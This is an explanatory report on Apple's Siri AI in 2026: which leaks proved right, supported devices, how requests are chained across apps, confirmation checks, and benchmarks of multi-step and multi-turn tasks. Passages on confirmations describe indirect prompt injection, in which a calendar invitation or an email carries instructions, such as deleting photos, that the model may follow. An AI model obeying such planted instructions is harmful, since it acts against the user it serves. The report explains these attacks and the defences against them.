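Developers could try Siri AI on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset from the day of the announcement, and on the Apple Watch in a later test version. Three days before the announcement, Gurman had said there might be a waitlist. Apple did not mention one in either press release, but this is only weak evidence against it, since Apple could add a waitlist without a press release.

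In its broader release, *WWDC26* (2026), Apple announced that some Apple Intelligence features, including image generation, would have daily limits because they depend on large models running on servers. Most subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service, would get higher limits. Apple did not say how many requests it would allow. As of November, Apple also warned on its product page of usage limits for writing with Siri and for creating an automation from a description.

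Apple announced the release dates for Siri AI at its iPhone event on September 9. 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month* reported that Lilian Rincon, who runs marketing for Apple's AI products, gave the dates as September 14 for English and October for five more languages. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported the same dates, and Apple met both.

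Rincon's October list for Siri AI did not include German, Italian or Turkish, which were among the 16 languages Apple Intelligence supported in September. Someone with an iPhone set to German could therefore use some of Apple's AI features but not the new Siri. Apple also did not offer Siri AI in China or, on iPhones and iPads, in the European Union.

### Which devices can run it

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, from 2023, and on every iPhone 16 and later model, but not on the ordinary iPhone 15. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, and the Vision Pro. On an Apple Watch, it needs a compatible iPhone nearby.

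Apple's two press releases differ on which watches qualify. The list starts at the Apple Watch Series 10 in the Siri AI release and at the Series 9 in the broader release. Only the broader release lists the MacBook Neo, a laptop with an iPhone chip. Two weeks after the public release, Christoffel (2026) was still explaining to 9to5Mac's readers which products qualified, in *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*.

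Some features need still newer hardware. Apple reserved its most powerful on-device model for the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, and for iPads with an M4 chip and Macs with an M3 chip or later, provided they have at least 12 gigabytes of memory. The model gives Siri more expressive voices, with adjustable pace and tone, and makes dictation more accurate. The Vision Pro with the M5 chip also gets the model and the voices.

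The standard iPhone 17 is not on this second list, although it was less than a year old in June, so its owners get Siri AI without those voices or the better dictation. Reviewers who try Siri AI on an iPhone 17 Pro are therefore using a somewhat different product from the one on an iPhone 15 Pro.

### The claims and their outcomes

The table compares the main claims from before the conference with what Apple announced on June 8 or had released by November. "Confirmed" means the feature exists, whether or not it works well.

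| Claim | What Apple announced or released | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities promised in 2024 would arrive in iOS 26.4 | They arrived in iOS 27 | Wrong |
| Apple would unveil a conversational Siri in June and release it in September | June 8 and September 14 | Confirmed |
| The standalone Siri app was for internal testing only (January) | Apple released the app to the public | Wrong; Gurman reversed this in March |
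| The Siri app would keep past conversations and sync them through iCloud | It does both, and users can pin conversations | Confirmed |
| Users could hold a back-and-forth conversation | They can follow up on almost any response | Confirmed |
| Siri would handle several requests in one prompt | Apple describes actions across apps, but not several requests at once | Unclear from Apple's statements |
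| Siri would answer questions from the web | It searches the web and writes an answer | Confirmed |
| Google's technology would power the new Siri | Apple built its models with Google and Gemini | Confirmed |
| Users could choose Claude, Gemini and other chatbots inside Siri | They can choose ChatGPT; code for others exists | Partly confirmed |
| The Camera app would have a Siri mode that could pass photos to outside services | The mode exists; Apple does not mention the outside services | Partly confirmed |
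| Apple would label the new Siri as unfinished | Apple released it as a beta | Confirmed |
| Apple might use a waitlist | Apple did not mention one in its June releases | Unclear |
| Only newer devices would run it | The iPhone 15 Pro is among the oldest iPhones supported | Confirmed |
| Siri would become an "always-on agent" | It uses personal data and acts in apps, but is not a full agent | Partly confirmed |

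Both wrong claims were about what Apple would decide to release and when. Gurman was much more accurate about what Apple was building. The number of confirmed rows is not a fair measure of his reporting, because his reports of several features could have come from one look at the same test version. Apple published its device list on the first day, so the device cut-off does not depend on a leak.

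Apple said little about Google when it presented Siri AI to the public, and neither of the two June 8 releases names the company. MacTech's *Apple accelerates app development with new intelligence frameworks and advanced tools* (2026), which covered Apple's news for developers that day, described the new models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". This description fits the January agreement but does not confirm the model size Gurman reported.

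### Several requests at once

Apple's examples come close to Gurman's claim about handling several requests in one prompt, but don't match it. In the potluck example, the user first brainstorms and then asks for a recipe in Notes, so the requests come one after the other. Editing and sharing a set of photos takes two actions, but both belong to one task. Gurman's example about the weather, an appointment and a message puts three unrelated jobs into a single prompt. An assistant could do everything in Apple's release and still carry out only the first job in Gurman's prompt.

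The November product page does not settle the question either. Its examples are single actions, such as editing a message just sent or adding a song to a workout playlist. The page also describes a feature in Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks, that turns a written description into a series of actions across apps, but Apple does not present this as Siri splitting up a spoken sentence.

A developer raised the same question in *App Intents*, a post on Apple's developer site, asking how Siri AI "chain[s] multiple intents to fulfill a compound natural-language request". Apps offer their functions to Siri through the App Intents framework, in which a developer describes each action, or intent, separately, for example "create a note". The developer assumed that Siri AI can chain intents, so the question isn't evidence that it can. The direct way to confirm the claim is to give Siri AI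 a prompt like Gurman's and check that it does all three jobs correctly.

### Other chatbots, and what code can show

Apple's June announcement did not include Extensions, the system that Gurman said would bring rival chatbots into Siri. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, called Extensions the one very important feature still missing from iOS 27. Later that month, Mendes (2026) reported in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* that the test version let users choose only between Siri and ChatGPT. To do so, they held a finger on the Siri app's text field and tapped the "Ask…" option that appeared.

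iOS 27's code, however, contained features that were missing from the menu. On the day of the public release, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported on features that someone using the name "pdfu" had found in the system's private frameworks, which Apple keeps for its own software. One, called Model Delegation, would let Claude appear as a Siri extension in the same way as ChatGPT. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) described a settings area where users could pick the model behind Siri's writing tools and image generation. Bloomberg had reported in May that Apple would offer this choice.

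Other people can check a finding like this in the same version of iOS, and it shows that Apple's engineers did some work on the feature. But engineers often add code months before a feature is ready and leave it switched off, and they sometimes abandon the feature. Outsiders cannot tell from the code alone whether a feature is still in development or has been abandoned.

The day after the announcement, *Siri AI might display break reminders in long conversations* (Mendes, 2026) reported that iOS 27 contained references to break reminders that Siri may show during very long conversations. Apple had an obvious reason to want them, since some people become overly attached to chatbots and there have been reports of users developing delusional beliefs after long exchanges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already added measures to encourage healthier use, and ChatGPT can show break reminders.

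It is quite likely that someone at Apple worked on break reminders for Siri, but that doesn't mean users will ever see one, and Mendes wrote only "might" and "may". Chatting with Siri for an hour without getting a reminder would prove little, because Apple might have set the limit at two hours or left the feature off. Finding more code wouldn't settle whether users get reminders, but a screenshot of one on an ordinary user's phone would.

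The evidence for Extensions is stronger because it comes from two points in time. In March, Bloomberg quoted a message about Extensions from Apple's test software, and six months later pdfu found working parts of such a system in iOS 27. Apple had apparently kept the work, which makes a postponement more likely than a cancellation, though Apple also talked about a Gemini integration in 2024 and did not release it. In November, Apple's product page still did not mention Claude or Gemini as a choice inside Siri.

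### The agent that Apple is still hiring for

*Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Apple began to extend what Siri AI can do in apps with a preview on November 3, which let developers add custom actions and multi-step skills to their apps. Developers could test these internally at once but would have to wait until spring to submit them to the App Store. Siri AI's control over Apple's own apps would also grow gradually. *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (AppleInsider, 2026) reported that testers of iOS 27.3 could already hand some tasks to Siri, with more to follow in 2027.

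Even with iOS 27.3, Siri AI would not be a full agent, according to The Straits Times' *Apple is working on AI agent for device control* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg article from November 20. Siri AI could use an outside app to book a car or a restaurant table, whereas a full agent would carry out complex tasks across several apps in the background with little further instruction.

The same article reported that Apple had advertised for people to build such an agent. One listing was for a senior engineering manager to work on a "proactive, agentic AI assistant" that would write code, browse the web, control apps and navigate devices for the user. Apple wanted it to "use a computer the way a capable person does" and to hand parts of a task to specialized subagents, which are AI agents working under it.

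Siri AI can act in an outside app only if the developer has connected the app's functions to it. The listing mentions "general-purpose computer-use agents", which operate the screen themselves, clicking buttons and filling in forms as a person would. Such an agent could in principle use an app even if the developer hasn't connected it to Siri. It could also do more damage, and Apple wrote that agents able to run code and use passwords need strict permissions, sandboxing (keeping a program isolated from the rest of the system) and transparency.

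Apple was already making it harder for other companies' agents to control a Mac. In the test version of macOS 27.3, a ChatGPT user had to go through 14 steps to allow this, up from four. Apple presented the change as protection for its customers, while some AI companies and users suspected that it wanted to slow down competitors. Both could be true, since Apple was by then planning a competing product. Meta's agent, Muse, which books restaurants and travel, was second among the App Store's free apps on November 19.

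A job listing is a public statement by Apple, so it does not have the weaknesses of an anonymous leak. But it is also an advertisement meant to attract ambitious engineers, and it describes what Apple hopes to build. Apple wrote that a team was already working on the "foundation for that future" and that the new manager would help "make it real". This wording does not fit software that Apple had released two months earlier.

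In that light, the "always-on agent" in Gurman's May report looks like an overstatement of what iOS 27 would contain. The parts he described, such as the use of personal data and actions across apps, did arrive. A few other new features also run without a fresh request each time. Safari can watch a web page for a price change, and the iPhone can show a confirmation code when its owner calls an airline. But these are narrow tasks that Apple defined in advance. Bloomberg now described an actual always-on agent as in early development, with a launch at the end of 2027 at the earliest, about 19 months after the May report.

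## How Siri AI handles a request with several parts

### The old command pipeline

Voice assistants of the old Siri's generation usually worked in four steps. They turned speech into text, then used a classifier (a program trained to sort inputs into categories) to match the text to one command on a fixed list, such as "set a timer". Next they searched the text for the details the command needed, such as the timer's length. Finally they ran the command and answered.

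That is the textbook design rather than Apple's own account of the old Siri, but it fits what Apple's engineers have since said. In a question-and-answer session at WWDC, Apple (2026) said that commands previously "had to be very specific". Nikola Mrkšić, a former Siri researcher, said more generally in Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* that Apple had built the assistant for a very different era of AI.

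If someone asks such a system to "check the weather and set a timer for ten minutes", the classifier has to pick one command. If it picks the timer, the system finds "ten minutes" in the sentence and drops the weather. If the request is "Text Ana that I'm late and set a timer for ten minutes", the system may include the timer instruction in the message to Ana, because a text message can contain any words.

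Splitting the sentence at every "and" doesn't fix this, because "text Ana and Ben" and "remind me to buy bread and milk" are each one request. Even a correct split would not be enough for "get directions to the station and send them to Ana", because the pipeline ends after one action and keeps no result that "them" could refer to.

### What the system orchestrator connects

In Siri AI, a large language model reads the whole request and picks the actions. The system orchestrator, part of the operating system, connects that model to the rest of the system. According to TechRadar, speech recognition first turns the request into text. The orchestrator then builds a prompt, the input for a language model, and sends it to one of Apple's models. In a talk quoted in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Federighi said the orchestrator can use the Spotlight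 index, the App Toolbox and the content of the screen.

Siri AI gets its personal context from the Spotlight index, a searchable store of the user's content. Apps add entities to the index, each a structured description of one thing, such as a photo or a calendar event, with its type, an identifier and relevant properties. Searches match meaning as well as exact words. In Apple's developer session *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), a request for messages "about movies" finds the ones that mention film titles.

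The App Toolbox gives Siri AI access to the actions that apps declare through App Intents. Apple provides templates for common actions, called app schemas. The template for sending a message, for instance, specifies a recipient and the content, and how Siri should ask for whatever is missing. When an app's action follows a template, it becomes a tool that the Siri model can use, as an engineer explained in Apple's *Secure your app* (2026). The model decides which tool to use and what details to fill in. These are the same kinds of details the old pipeline needed, but the user can now phrase the request freely and the model can use more than one tool to handle it.

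Siri can read any text on the screen, but reading alone does not let it act on that text. If an app shows a list of songs, Siri reads the titles only as text. Apple (2026) showed in a session on advanced features how developers link each visible item to its entity, so that a user can say "play the third one".

The index and the toolbox work entirely on the device, according to Apple. The language model may run on a server, because the orchestrator sends more sophisticated requests to Private Cloud Compute. Apple has not published how the orchestrator decides which requests to send. 9to5Mac reported that Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, named "agentic tool use" among the jobs for AFM Cloud Pro, the most capable server model. A request that needs several actions in a row seems to fit that description, so it probably goes to a server.

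A server model can also take in more text at once, which is a practical reason to use one. Apple's engineers said the on-device model that Apple offers to app developers can take in 4,096 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), against about 32,000 for the server model. Siri AI's own limits may differ, but the descriptions of the tools, the search results and the conversation so far all have to fit within them. If the model does run on a server, the orchestrator presumably has to send it the relevant search results, even though the index itself stays on the phone.

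Apple has described only in outline how Siri AI gets from one action to the next. In *Secure your app*, Apple described a loop for agents that developers build themselves. The model chooses an action, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again until it can answer the user. Siri AI very likely uses a similar loop, because the model cannot send a photo that it has not yet found.

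### Finding, cropping and sending a photo

The table traces the request "find the photo from Saturday, crop it and send it to Ana" through each stage. "Documented" means Apple has described the mechanism, though not for this exact request.

| Stage | What it starts with | What it passes on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The user's voice | The text of the request | Documented |
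| Orchestrator | The text and its context | A prompt for a model on the device or a server | Documented in outline |
| Photo search | A description: a photo, taken on Saturday | One photo's entity | Search documented; the handling of "Saturday" inferred |
| Crop | The photo and the area to keep | The cropped photo | Action documented; its result inferred |
| Contact search | The name "Ana" | One contact and a messaging app | Documented |
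| Transfer | The cropped photo | An image that the messaging app can accept | Documented |
| Sending | The contact and the image | A draft to check, or a sent message | Documented; when Siri asks first is only partly known |

The search for the photo is the step most likely to go wrong. In a sample app for developers, Apple describes each photo by its creation date, location and other properties, so the search has a date to compare with Saturday's. But the user probably took several photos that day. Siri AI can show similar items and ask the user to choose, and Apple has demonstrated this with contacts and calendar events, but it is unknown whether Siri AI would ask or guess in this case. If it guessed wrong, Ana would get the wrong picture even if every later stage worked.

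Cropping is on Apple's list of actions for photo apps, but "crop it" does not specify which part of the picture to keep. Siri could ask the user or choose a frame itself, perhaps around the people in the photo. In Apple's code examples, an action usually returns what it made or changed, such as a new album. A crop action that followed this pattern would return the cropped photo, and Siri would need to send that version to Ana instead of the original.

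If the user knows two people called Ana, Siri can show a list. It also has to pick a messaging app. Apps can report to the system when the user sends a message from the app's own screen, and after enough messages to the same person, Siri may infer which app to use, according to Apple. If an app sends too many of these reports, the system may ignore them.

The orchestrator then transfers the photo from the photo app to the messaging app, so the photo app needs no information about the destination. Developers declare the formats in which their app can export content, and Apple's sample photo app exports PNG files. The messaging app's developer also has to declare what that app accepts.

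### When Siri asks first

The system estimates the risk of each action before running it. In *Secure your app*, Apple explained that the estimate combines fixed information about the type of action with the current state of the system. Actions that delete things, send data out or change shared content count as riskier. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user declines. Siri is therefore more likely to ask for confirmation for an event with guests than for a private one.

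The confirmation protects against indirect prompt injection as well as misunderstandings. In such an attack, a stranger might send the user a calendar invitation that contains instructions for the model, such as an order to delete photos, and the model may follow them. Apple acknowledged that nobody has solved this problem, but the confirmation at least lets the user refuse before the model acts.

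To support the check, Apple requires developers who let Siri send messages to also provide an action that drafts one. Apple showed that an app without this action will not compile. Its demonstrations differ on when the user sees the draft. *Code-along* (Kang, 2026), an Apple session about a sample calendar app, describes double-checking a message to picnic guests and then saying "Send it". In *Build intelligent Siri experiences*, Siri sends a message to a contact called Glow without opening the app, and the presenter mentions no confirmation. Siri will therefore probably ask before it sends the photo to Ana, but Apple has not promised that it always will.

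Another check applies when the phone is locked, because anyone holding it could talk to Siri. Each of Apple's templates sets whether the user must unlock the phone first, and developers can make that rule stricter but not looser. They can also add their own confirmations, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an exchange on Apple's developer forum.

Siri may crop the photo before it asks whether to send the message, so saying no would stop the message but not the crop. Apple's engineers did not discuss in these sessions whether Siri would then restore the original.

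### "Send it to Ben too"

Now the user adds, "Send it to Ben too." Siri has to work out that "it" means the cropped photo rather than the original. "Too" means Ben should get his own message and Ana's should stay as it is, although the user might instead want a group chat with both of them. Siri does not have to repeat the search or the crop. It needs only one new action, sending the same image to Ben, and probably a new confirmation because the recipient has changed.

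Apple showed follow-ups of this kind in Kang's demonstration. The user asks who is coming to a picnic and then says "Move it to noon… actually 11:30 am". Siri has to interpret "it" as the picnic and 11:30 as a correction to noon. The user then asks Siri to text the attendees about the change, which requires both the guest list and the new time. A little later, the user asks "How long will it take to drive there?" and Siri gives an estimate for the picnic's location.

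Some follow-ups cancel an earlier instruction. For example, Kang makes an event repeat weekly and then says "Actually, do not repeat this event". If Siri passed the calendar app an empty repeat setting, the app could not tell whether to remove the repetition or leave it alone. App Intents therefore distinguishes between a new value, a value the user has cleared, and a value not mentioned in the request.

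Apple has said less about how Siri AI remembers the conversation. The simplest explanation is that each new prompt includes the earlier exchanges and the results of earlier actions. Apple said that the system already tracks what people do in an app through Siri, and that it keeps a temporary transcript of the actions that apps report. It is unclear how long the transcript lasts. Users can reopen an old conversation in the Siri app, but a week later Siri AI may no longer connect "it" to the photo.

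### Independent and dependent requests

Checking the weather and setting a timer are independent requests. Siri can handle them in either order, and if it fails to get the forecast, the timer still works. When a user asks Siri to get directions and then send them, the second request depends on the first.

As an illustration, if every step worked 95% of the time and failures were unrelated, two independent one-step requests would both succeed about 90% of the time, and at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. A chain of four dependent steps would finish only about 81% of the time, and a failure at any step would usually leave the user without the result. Success rates measured in real systems may not follow this pattern.

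When one part of a request depends on another, it also needs the earlier result in a form it can use. If a user asks Siri to get directions and send them to a friend, "them" could mean a map link, a written list of turns or just the address. Apple has documented part of this kind of transfer. Cassinelli's *WWDC26 Sessions* reproduces the summary of a session in which a travel app exports a landmark as a structured place so that Maps can give directions to it. To send directions to a friend, Maps instead has to export something that a messaging app can accept.

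During the WWDC keynote, Apple demonstrated a longer chain of dependent steps. A presenter asked for the World Cup schedule and then for help planning a party for one match. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that Siri suggested dishes from the two countries, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, and drafted an invitation with the menu for a group chat. The invitation depended on the menu, which depended partly on the messages. The demonstration was staged, so it shows what Apple designed Siri AI to do, not how often it succeeds.

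Siri can sometimes handle what sounds like two requests with a single action. In Kang's demonstration, the user says "change this to repeat weekly and move it to my Deep Space calendar". The action for updating an event has separate fields for the repetition and the calendar, so Siri can make both changes at once. The old pipeline might well have had trouble with this request.

None of the examples in these developer sessions combines unrelated tasks in one sentence, as Gurman's example of the weather, an appointment and a message does. Siri AI can probably handle such a request, because a model that can choose a second action after the first can do so whether or not the two are related. With unrelated tasks, it also doesn't have to pass results from one to the next.

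Even a harmless timer can require confirmation. Apple's timer template includes an optional label, which the model writes, so instructions hidden in an email could end up there. If the user later asked Siri to list the timers, the model would read those instructions again. Apple therefore does not fully exempt timers from the risk check.

### What developers have to do

To make an app fully available to Siri, developers describe its content as entities, add it to the Spotlight index, and match the app's actions to Apple's templates. They also mark what is visible on the screen and declare what the app can send or receive. Developers must keep the index current, or Siri could offer a photo that the user has deleted. When an app has too much content to index, or keeps it on a server, the developer can let Siri pass the user's words to the app's own search. Apple warned that a simple text search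 of this kind cannot match by meaning.

Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 categories of templates that work with Siri AI, including photos, messages, calendars, mail, maps, notes and reminders. Eight more categories, such as spreadsheets, word processors and web browsers, work only in the Shortcuts app. Apple's engineers illustrated Siri AI's search with a request for a book by a certain author, although books belong to a category limited to Shortcuts.

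The two main alternatives for an app that fits no category are to let Siri open the app's own search with the user's query and to use App Shortcuts, which links particular phrases to particular actions. In the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer recommended App Shortcuts for such apps and gave the limit as 10 actions per app. App Shortcuts works much like the old Siri, because the user has to know roughly the right phrase. Other developers were not sure what would reach Siri AI at all. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a discussion that zulfishah started, one wrote that the documentation was "ambiguous and at times contradictory". The custom actions that Apple previewed in November should reduce the problem from spring 2027.

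At WWDC, a developer asked why Apple insisted on fixed templates when ChatGPT and Claude can work from a written description of what a tool does. The engineers answered that templates make different apps behave alike and include safety checks. They added that Apple can train its model on the typical phrases for each action, in every language, so developers don't have to. The safety argument is persuasive because Apple can mark "delete photos" as risky once and cover every photo app, whereas with free descriptions the system would have to judge the risk itself. The drawback is that a budgeting app has to wait until Apple writes templates for finance.

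Following the templates has not always been enough to make a request work. *PSA*, a developer's forum post, reports that Siri could edit photos in the developer's app only when the code used the name "AssetEntity" for a photo. With two other names, the request failed before it reached the app, although Apple's guidance allows developers to choose their own names. In *Receiving an on‑screen image from another app via App Intents / Siri*, another developer wanted to let people viewing a picture in Apple's Photos app ask Siri to filter it in the developer's app. Three methods failed, and in one, Siri opened the app without the picture.

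Importing a photo can also require more than one action. One developer's app provided the template for putting photos into an album, but Siri repeatedly refused to add images to the app. In *Can I import images into my app with App Intent Schemas?*, an Apple engineer replied that the app also needed the template for creating photos and a declaration that it could accept photos from elsewhere.

Siri AI also gained access to other companies' apps gradually during the summer. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that when Siri AI began to read data from these apps in the third test version of iOS 27, the only examples anyone had found were battery levels from electric-car apps. A colleague of Lovejoy's tried it with his own car and got no result. These are scattered reports, and Apple may have fixed some of the faults since. But they suggest that the request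 about Ana's photo is more likely to work in Apple's Photos and Messages than in apps from two other companies, each of which has to make its own part work correctly.

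## Experiments on multi-step requests and long conversations

Apple's developer sessions explain how Siri AI can carry out several actions in a row, and the forum posts describe single requests that failed, but neither gives a success rate. Researchers measure success rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they give to many language models under the same conditions. The benchmarks for phone tasks and long conversations test other companies' models rather than Siri AI, but they cover the two abilities that Gurman's reports focus on.

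### A simulated phone

Apple researchers built an early benchmark of this kind. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulated a phone's contacts, messages, reminders and settings as databases. The tested model could read or change them with 34 tools, such as one for searching the contacts and one for sending a message. Another language model, GPT-4o, simulated the user, based on a description of what the user wanted and knew. GPT-4o continued the conversation until it judged the task complete or impossible.

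In one of the 1,032 scenarios, the user wants to send a message but the phone's cellular service is off. The tested model has to look up the contact, try to send the message, get an error, switch on the service and try again. A program then checks for milestones, which are required events, some of which must happen in a certain order. The service must be on before the message goes out, but the model may look up the contact before or after switching it on. At the end, the message database must contain roughly the right text, addressed to the right number. Telling the user that the message was sent doesn't count toward these milestones.

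Some scenarios also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. In one, the model could not find out the current time, so any calculation that needed it was bound to be wrong. GPT-4 made up a time and scored zero.

GPT-4o had the highest average score in 2024, 73.0 out of 100. It scored 87.8 on tasks that needed one tool and 80.1 on tasks that needed several. Models got partial credit for coming close to a milestone, so these scores are not the share of tasks completed.

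Some of the mistakes would also spoil a request like the one about Saturday's photo. Models often turned relative dates into the wrong calendar date, and in one case a search returned several places and the model chose the first without asking the user. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus tended to issue several commands at once even when one depended on another, which would be a problem for MacRumors' example of getting directions and then sending them to someone.

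### Current scores on phone tasks

Zhu, Wu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) built a much larger test along similar lines. *MobilePA-Bench* gave 14 models 1,705 tasks on a simulated phone with 212 tools. For some tasks, a program checks the commands the model issued. For others, it checks how the apps' records changed, since a model can often reach the same result in several ways. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 76.87%, about one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

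Such a small lead means little, because the overall score depends on how the researchers weighted four groups of tasks. The results for particular skills are more useful. The researchers looked closely at the best model from each of seven families, and all seven scored below 80% both at filling in the details of a command and at planning steps that depend on one another. Some were better at keeping track of what the user was referring to. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, for example, got 94.5% of those tasks right.

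Even the best models therefore fail about one task in four. But the researchers deliberately added obstacles, such as vague references, blocked permissions and software errors, so everyday requests are probably easier. The tasks and scoring also differ from those used in 2024, when GPT-4o scored 73.0, so the 76.87% result doesn't show that models have hardly improved.

Scores on a simulated iPhone are lower. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 apps and filled them with the data of a fictional San Franciscan, Jordan Avery. When Jordan orders food in one app, a charge appears in the banking app and a receipt in the mail app. One task is to find the latest Chipotle order, the matching charge and the receipt, and to write down any price differences in Notes. This task resembles the use of personal context that Apple promised for Siri.

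The tested models saw screenshots and operated the apps by tapping and typing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 52% of the 133 tasks. It completed 81.5% of the tasks within one app but only 37% of those that spanned two to eight apps. It also needed a structured description of the screen from Apple's developer tools to reach these scores, which an agent on an ordinary customer's phone could not get. With screenshots alone, it completed 26% of the tasks. Another language model judged the results and agreed with human judges on 89% of the runs the humans checked.

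Siri AI has an advantage over these models because it can use the actions that developers declare instead of having to find the right button. In the one comparison that Jang and colleagues made, structured tools for each app raised the score of Qwen3.5, a small open model, from 12.8% to 24.8%, so it still failed about three tasks out of four.

A model's score also depends heavily on the benchmark. In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model that scored 79.9 on AndroidWorld, whose 116 tasks include no commercial apps. The same model scored 59.6 on SPA-Bench, which uses real phones and 58 commercial apps, and 50.4 on MobileWorld. The app may also matter, even when the goal is the same. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) introduced a benchmark to study this, with 520 task-app pairs that set the same goal in several competing apps. A good result for Siri AI in Apple's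 Photos would therefore not show that it can do the same job in another company's photo app.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

A request that spans several apps is harder partly because more steps can go wrong. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are unrelated, as in the earlier four-step example, a three-step request succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and a ten-step request about 60%.

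| Success rate per step | Three steps all succeed | Ten steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% cuts the failure rate on ten-step requests from four in ten to one in ten.

The iPhone results look a bit like such a chain. If Claude Opus 4.6 attempted five single-app tasks in a row, with its 81.5% success rate on each, it would complete all five about 36% of the time. That is close to the 37% it reached on tasks with several apps. The match is partly a coincidence, because in more than half of the failures on those tasks, the leading models ran out of the 50 steps that the researchers allowed.

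The calculation also leaves out checking and retrying. When the message in Apple's benchmark fails to send, the model gets an error and can fix the cause. If a model detected every failure and retried once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step would fail 0.25% of the time, and all ten steps would succeed about 97.5% of the time. If it detected only half of its failures, all ten would succeed about 77% of the time.

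Whether retrying helps depends on what went wrong. A network fault may be gone a moment later, but a model that has confused two people called Ana will probably confuse them again. It may not retry at all, because sending a message to the wrong Ana produces no error. If the first message went out but the confirmation was lost, retrying sends it twice.

Several steps can also fail for the same reason. If the only fault were a lost connection that ruined 5% of requests entirely, a ten-step request would succeed 95% of the time, just like a one-step request. The 60% figure therefore illustrates how errors can add up and is not a forecast for a real assistant.

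### Requests spread over several messages

In conversation, people often give the details of a request bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects a model's answers. The researchers took instructions with a known correct result and split them into pieces. One original instruction asked for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5 on Spotify. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then mentions the two artists one at a time, and finally says how long each should play. By the end, the model has the same information as in the original and should issue the same commands.

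The researchers tried six kinds of task, including writing code, solving maths problems and issuing commands to apps. They ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, using a language model to play the user. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces. On app commands, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3.

When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the new wording did not cause the drop in performance.

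Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). The score for good runs fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So someone who asks for the same playlist twice in the same way might get the right one the first time and the wrong one the second.

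The models often answered too early, guessed the missing details and kept building on those guesses after the user had given the real ones. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message helped a little, raising GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it was given the complete instruction.

In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Laban and colleagues call the experiment a stress test. They think the losses would be larger with real users, because the simulated user always gave all the necessary information eventually. That is plausible for complicated requests, but they also expect the problem mainly in tasks where each new detail changes the whole answer. Many follow-ups to a voice assistant are simpler, such as "Send it to Ben too", which adds an action without changing the earlier ones.

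### What has changed with newer models

The paper won one of the conference's two Outstanding Paper awards. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) mentioned concerns about its dated models but considered the conclusions still relevant. Later tests mostly support that judgment. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested newer models and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

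*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These losses are not directly comparable with the 39% and 33%, which are percentages of the original score. Because all five models took the same test, comparing them is a fair way to see progress. Luna's loss was a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's. Losses were still relatively large on app commands, the task most like Siri AI's work.

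The researchers then replayed the conversations with the user's messages unchanged but each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Scores on app commands rose by 22.3 points on average, so the models' earlier replies had been causing much of the trouble. Scores on programming tasks fell by 13.3 points, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful work. An assistant like Siri AI might make fewer mistakes if it dropped some of its old replies, but it can't drop all of them. Without a record of the cropped photo, it could not know what "it" means in "Send it to Ben too".

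Other experiments had mixed results. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how personal assistants use evidence from a user's history, GPT-5's results hardly changed as the state of the conversation varied, while the open models lost between 43% and 100%. But in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for later ones, although some of the follow-up questions may have been harder.

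Siri AI can search the user's messages and mail, but search does not necessarily solve the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models that could search documents gave better answers but still did worse when a question came in pieces, partly because the pieces led the search to different documents.

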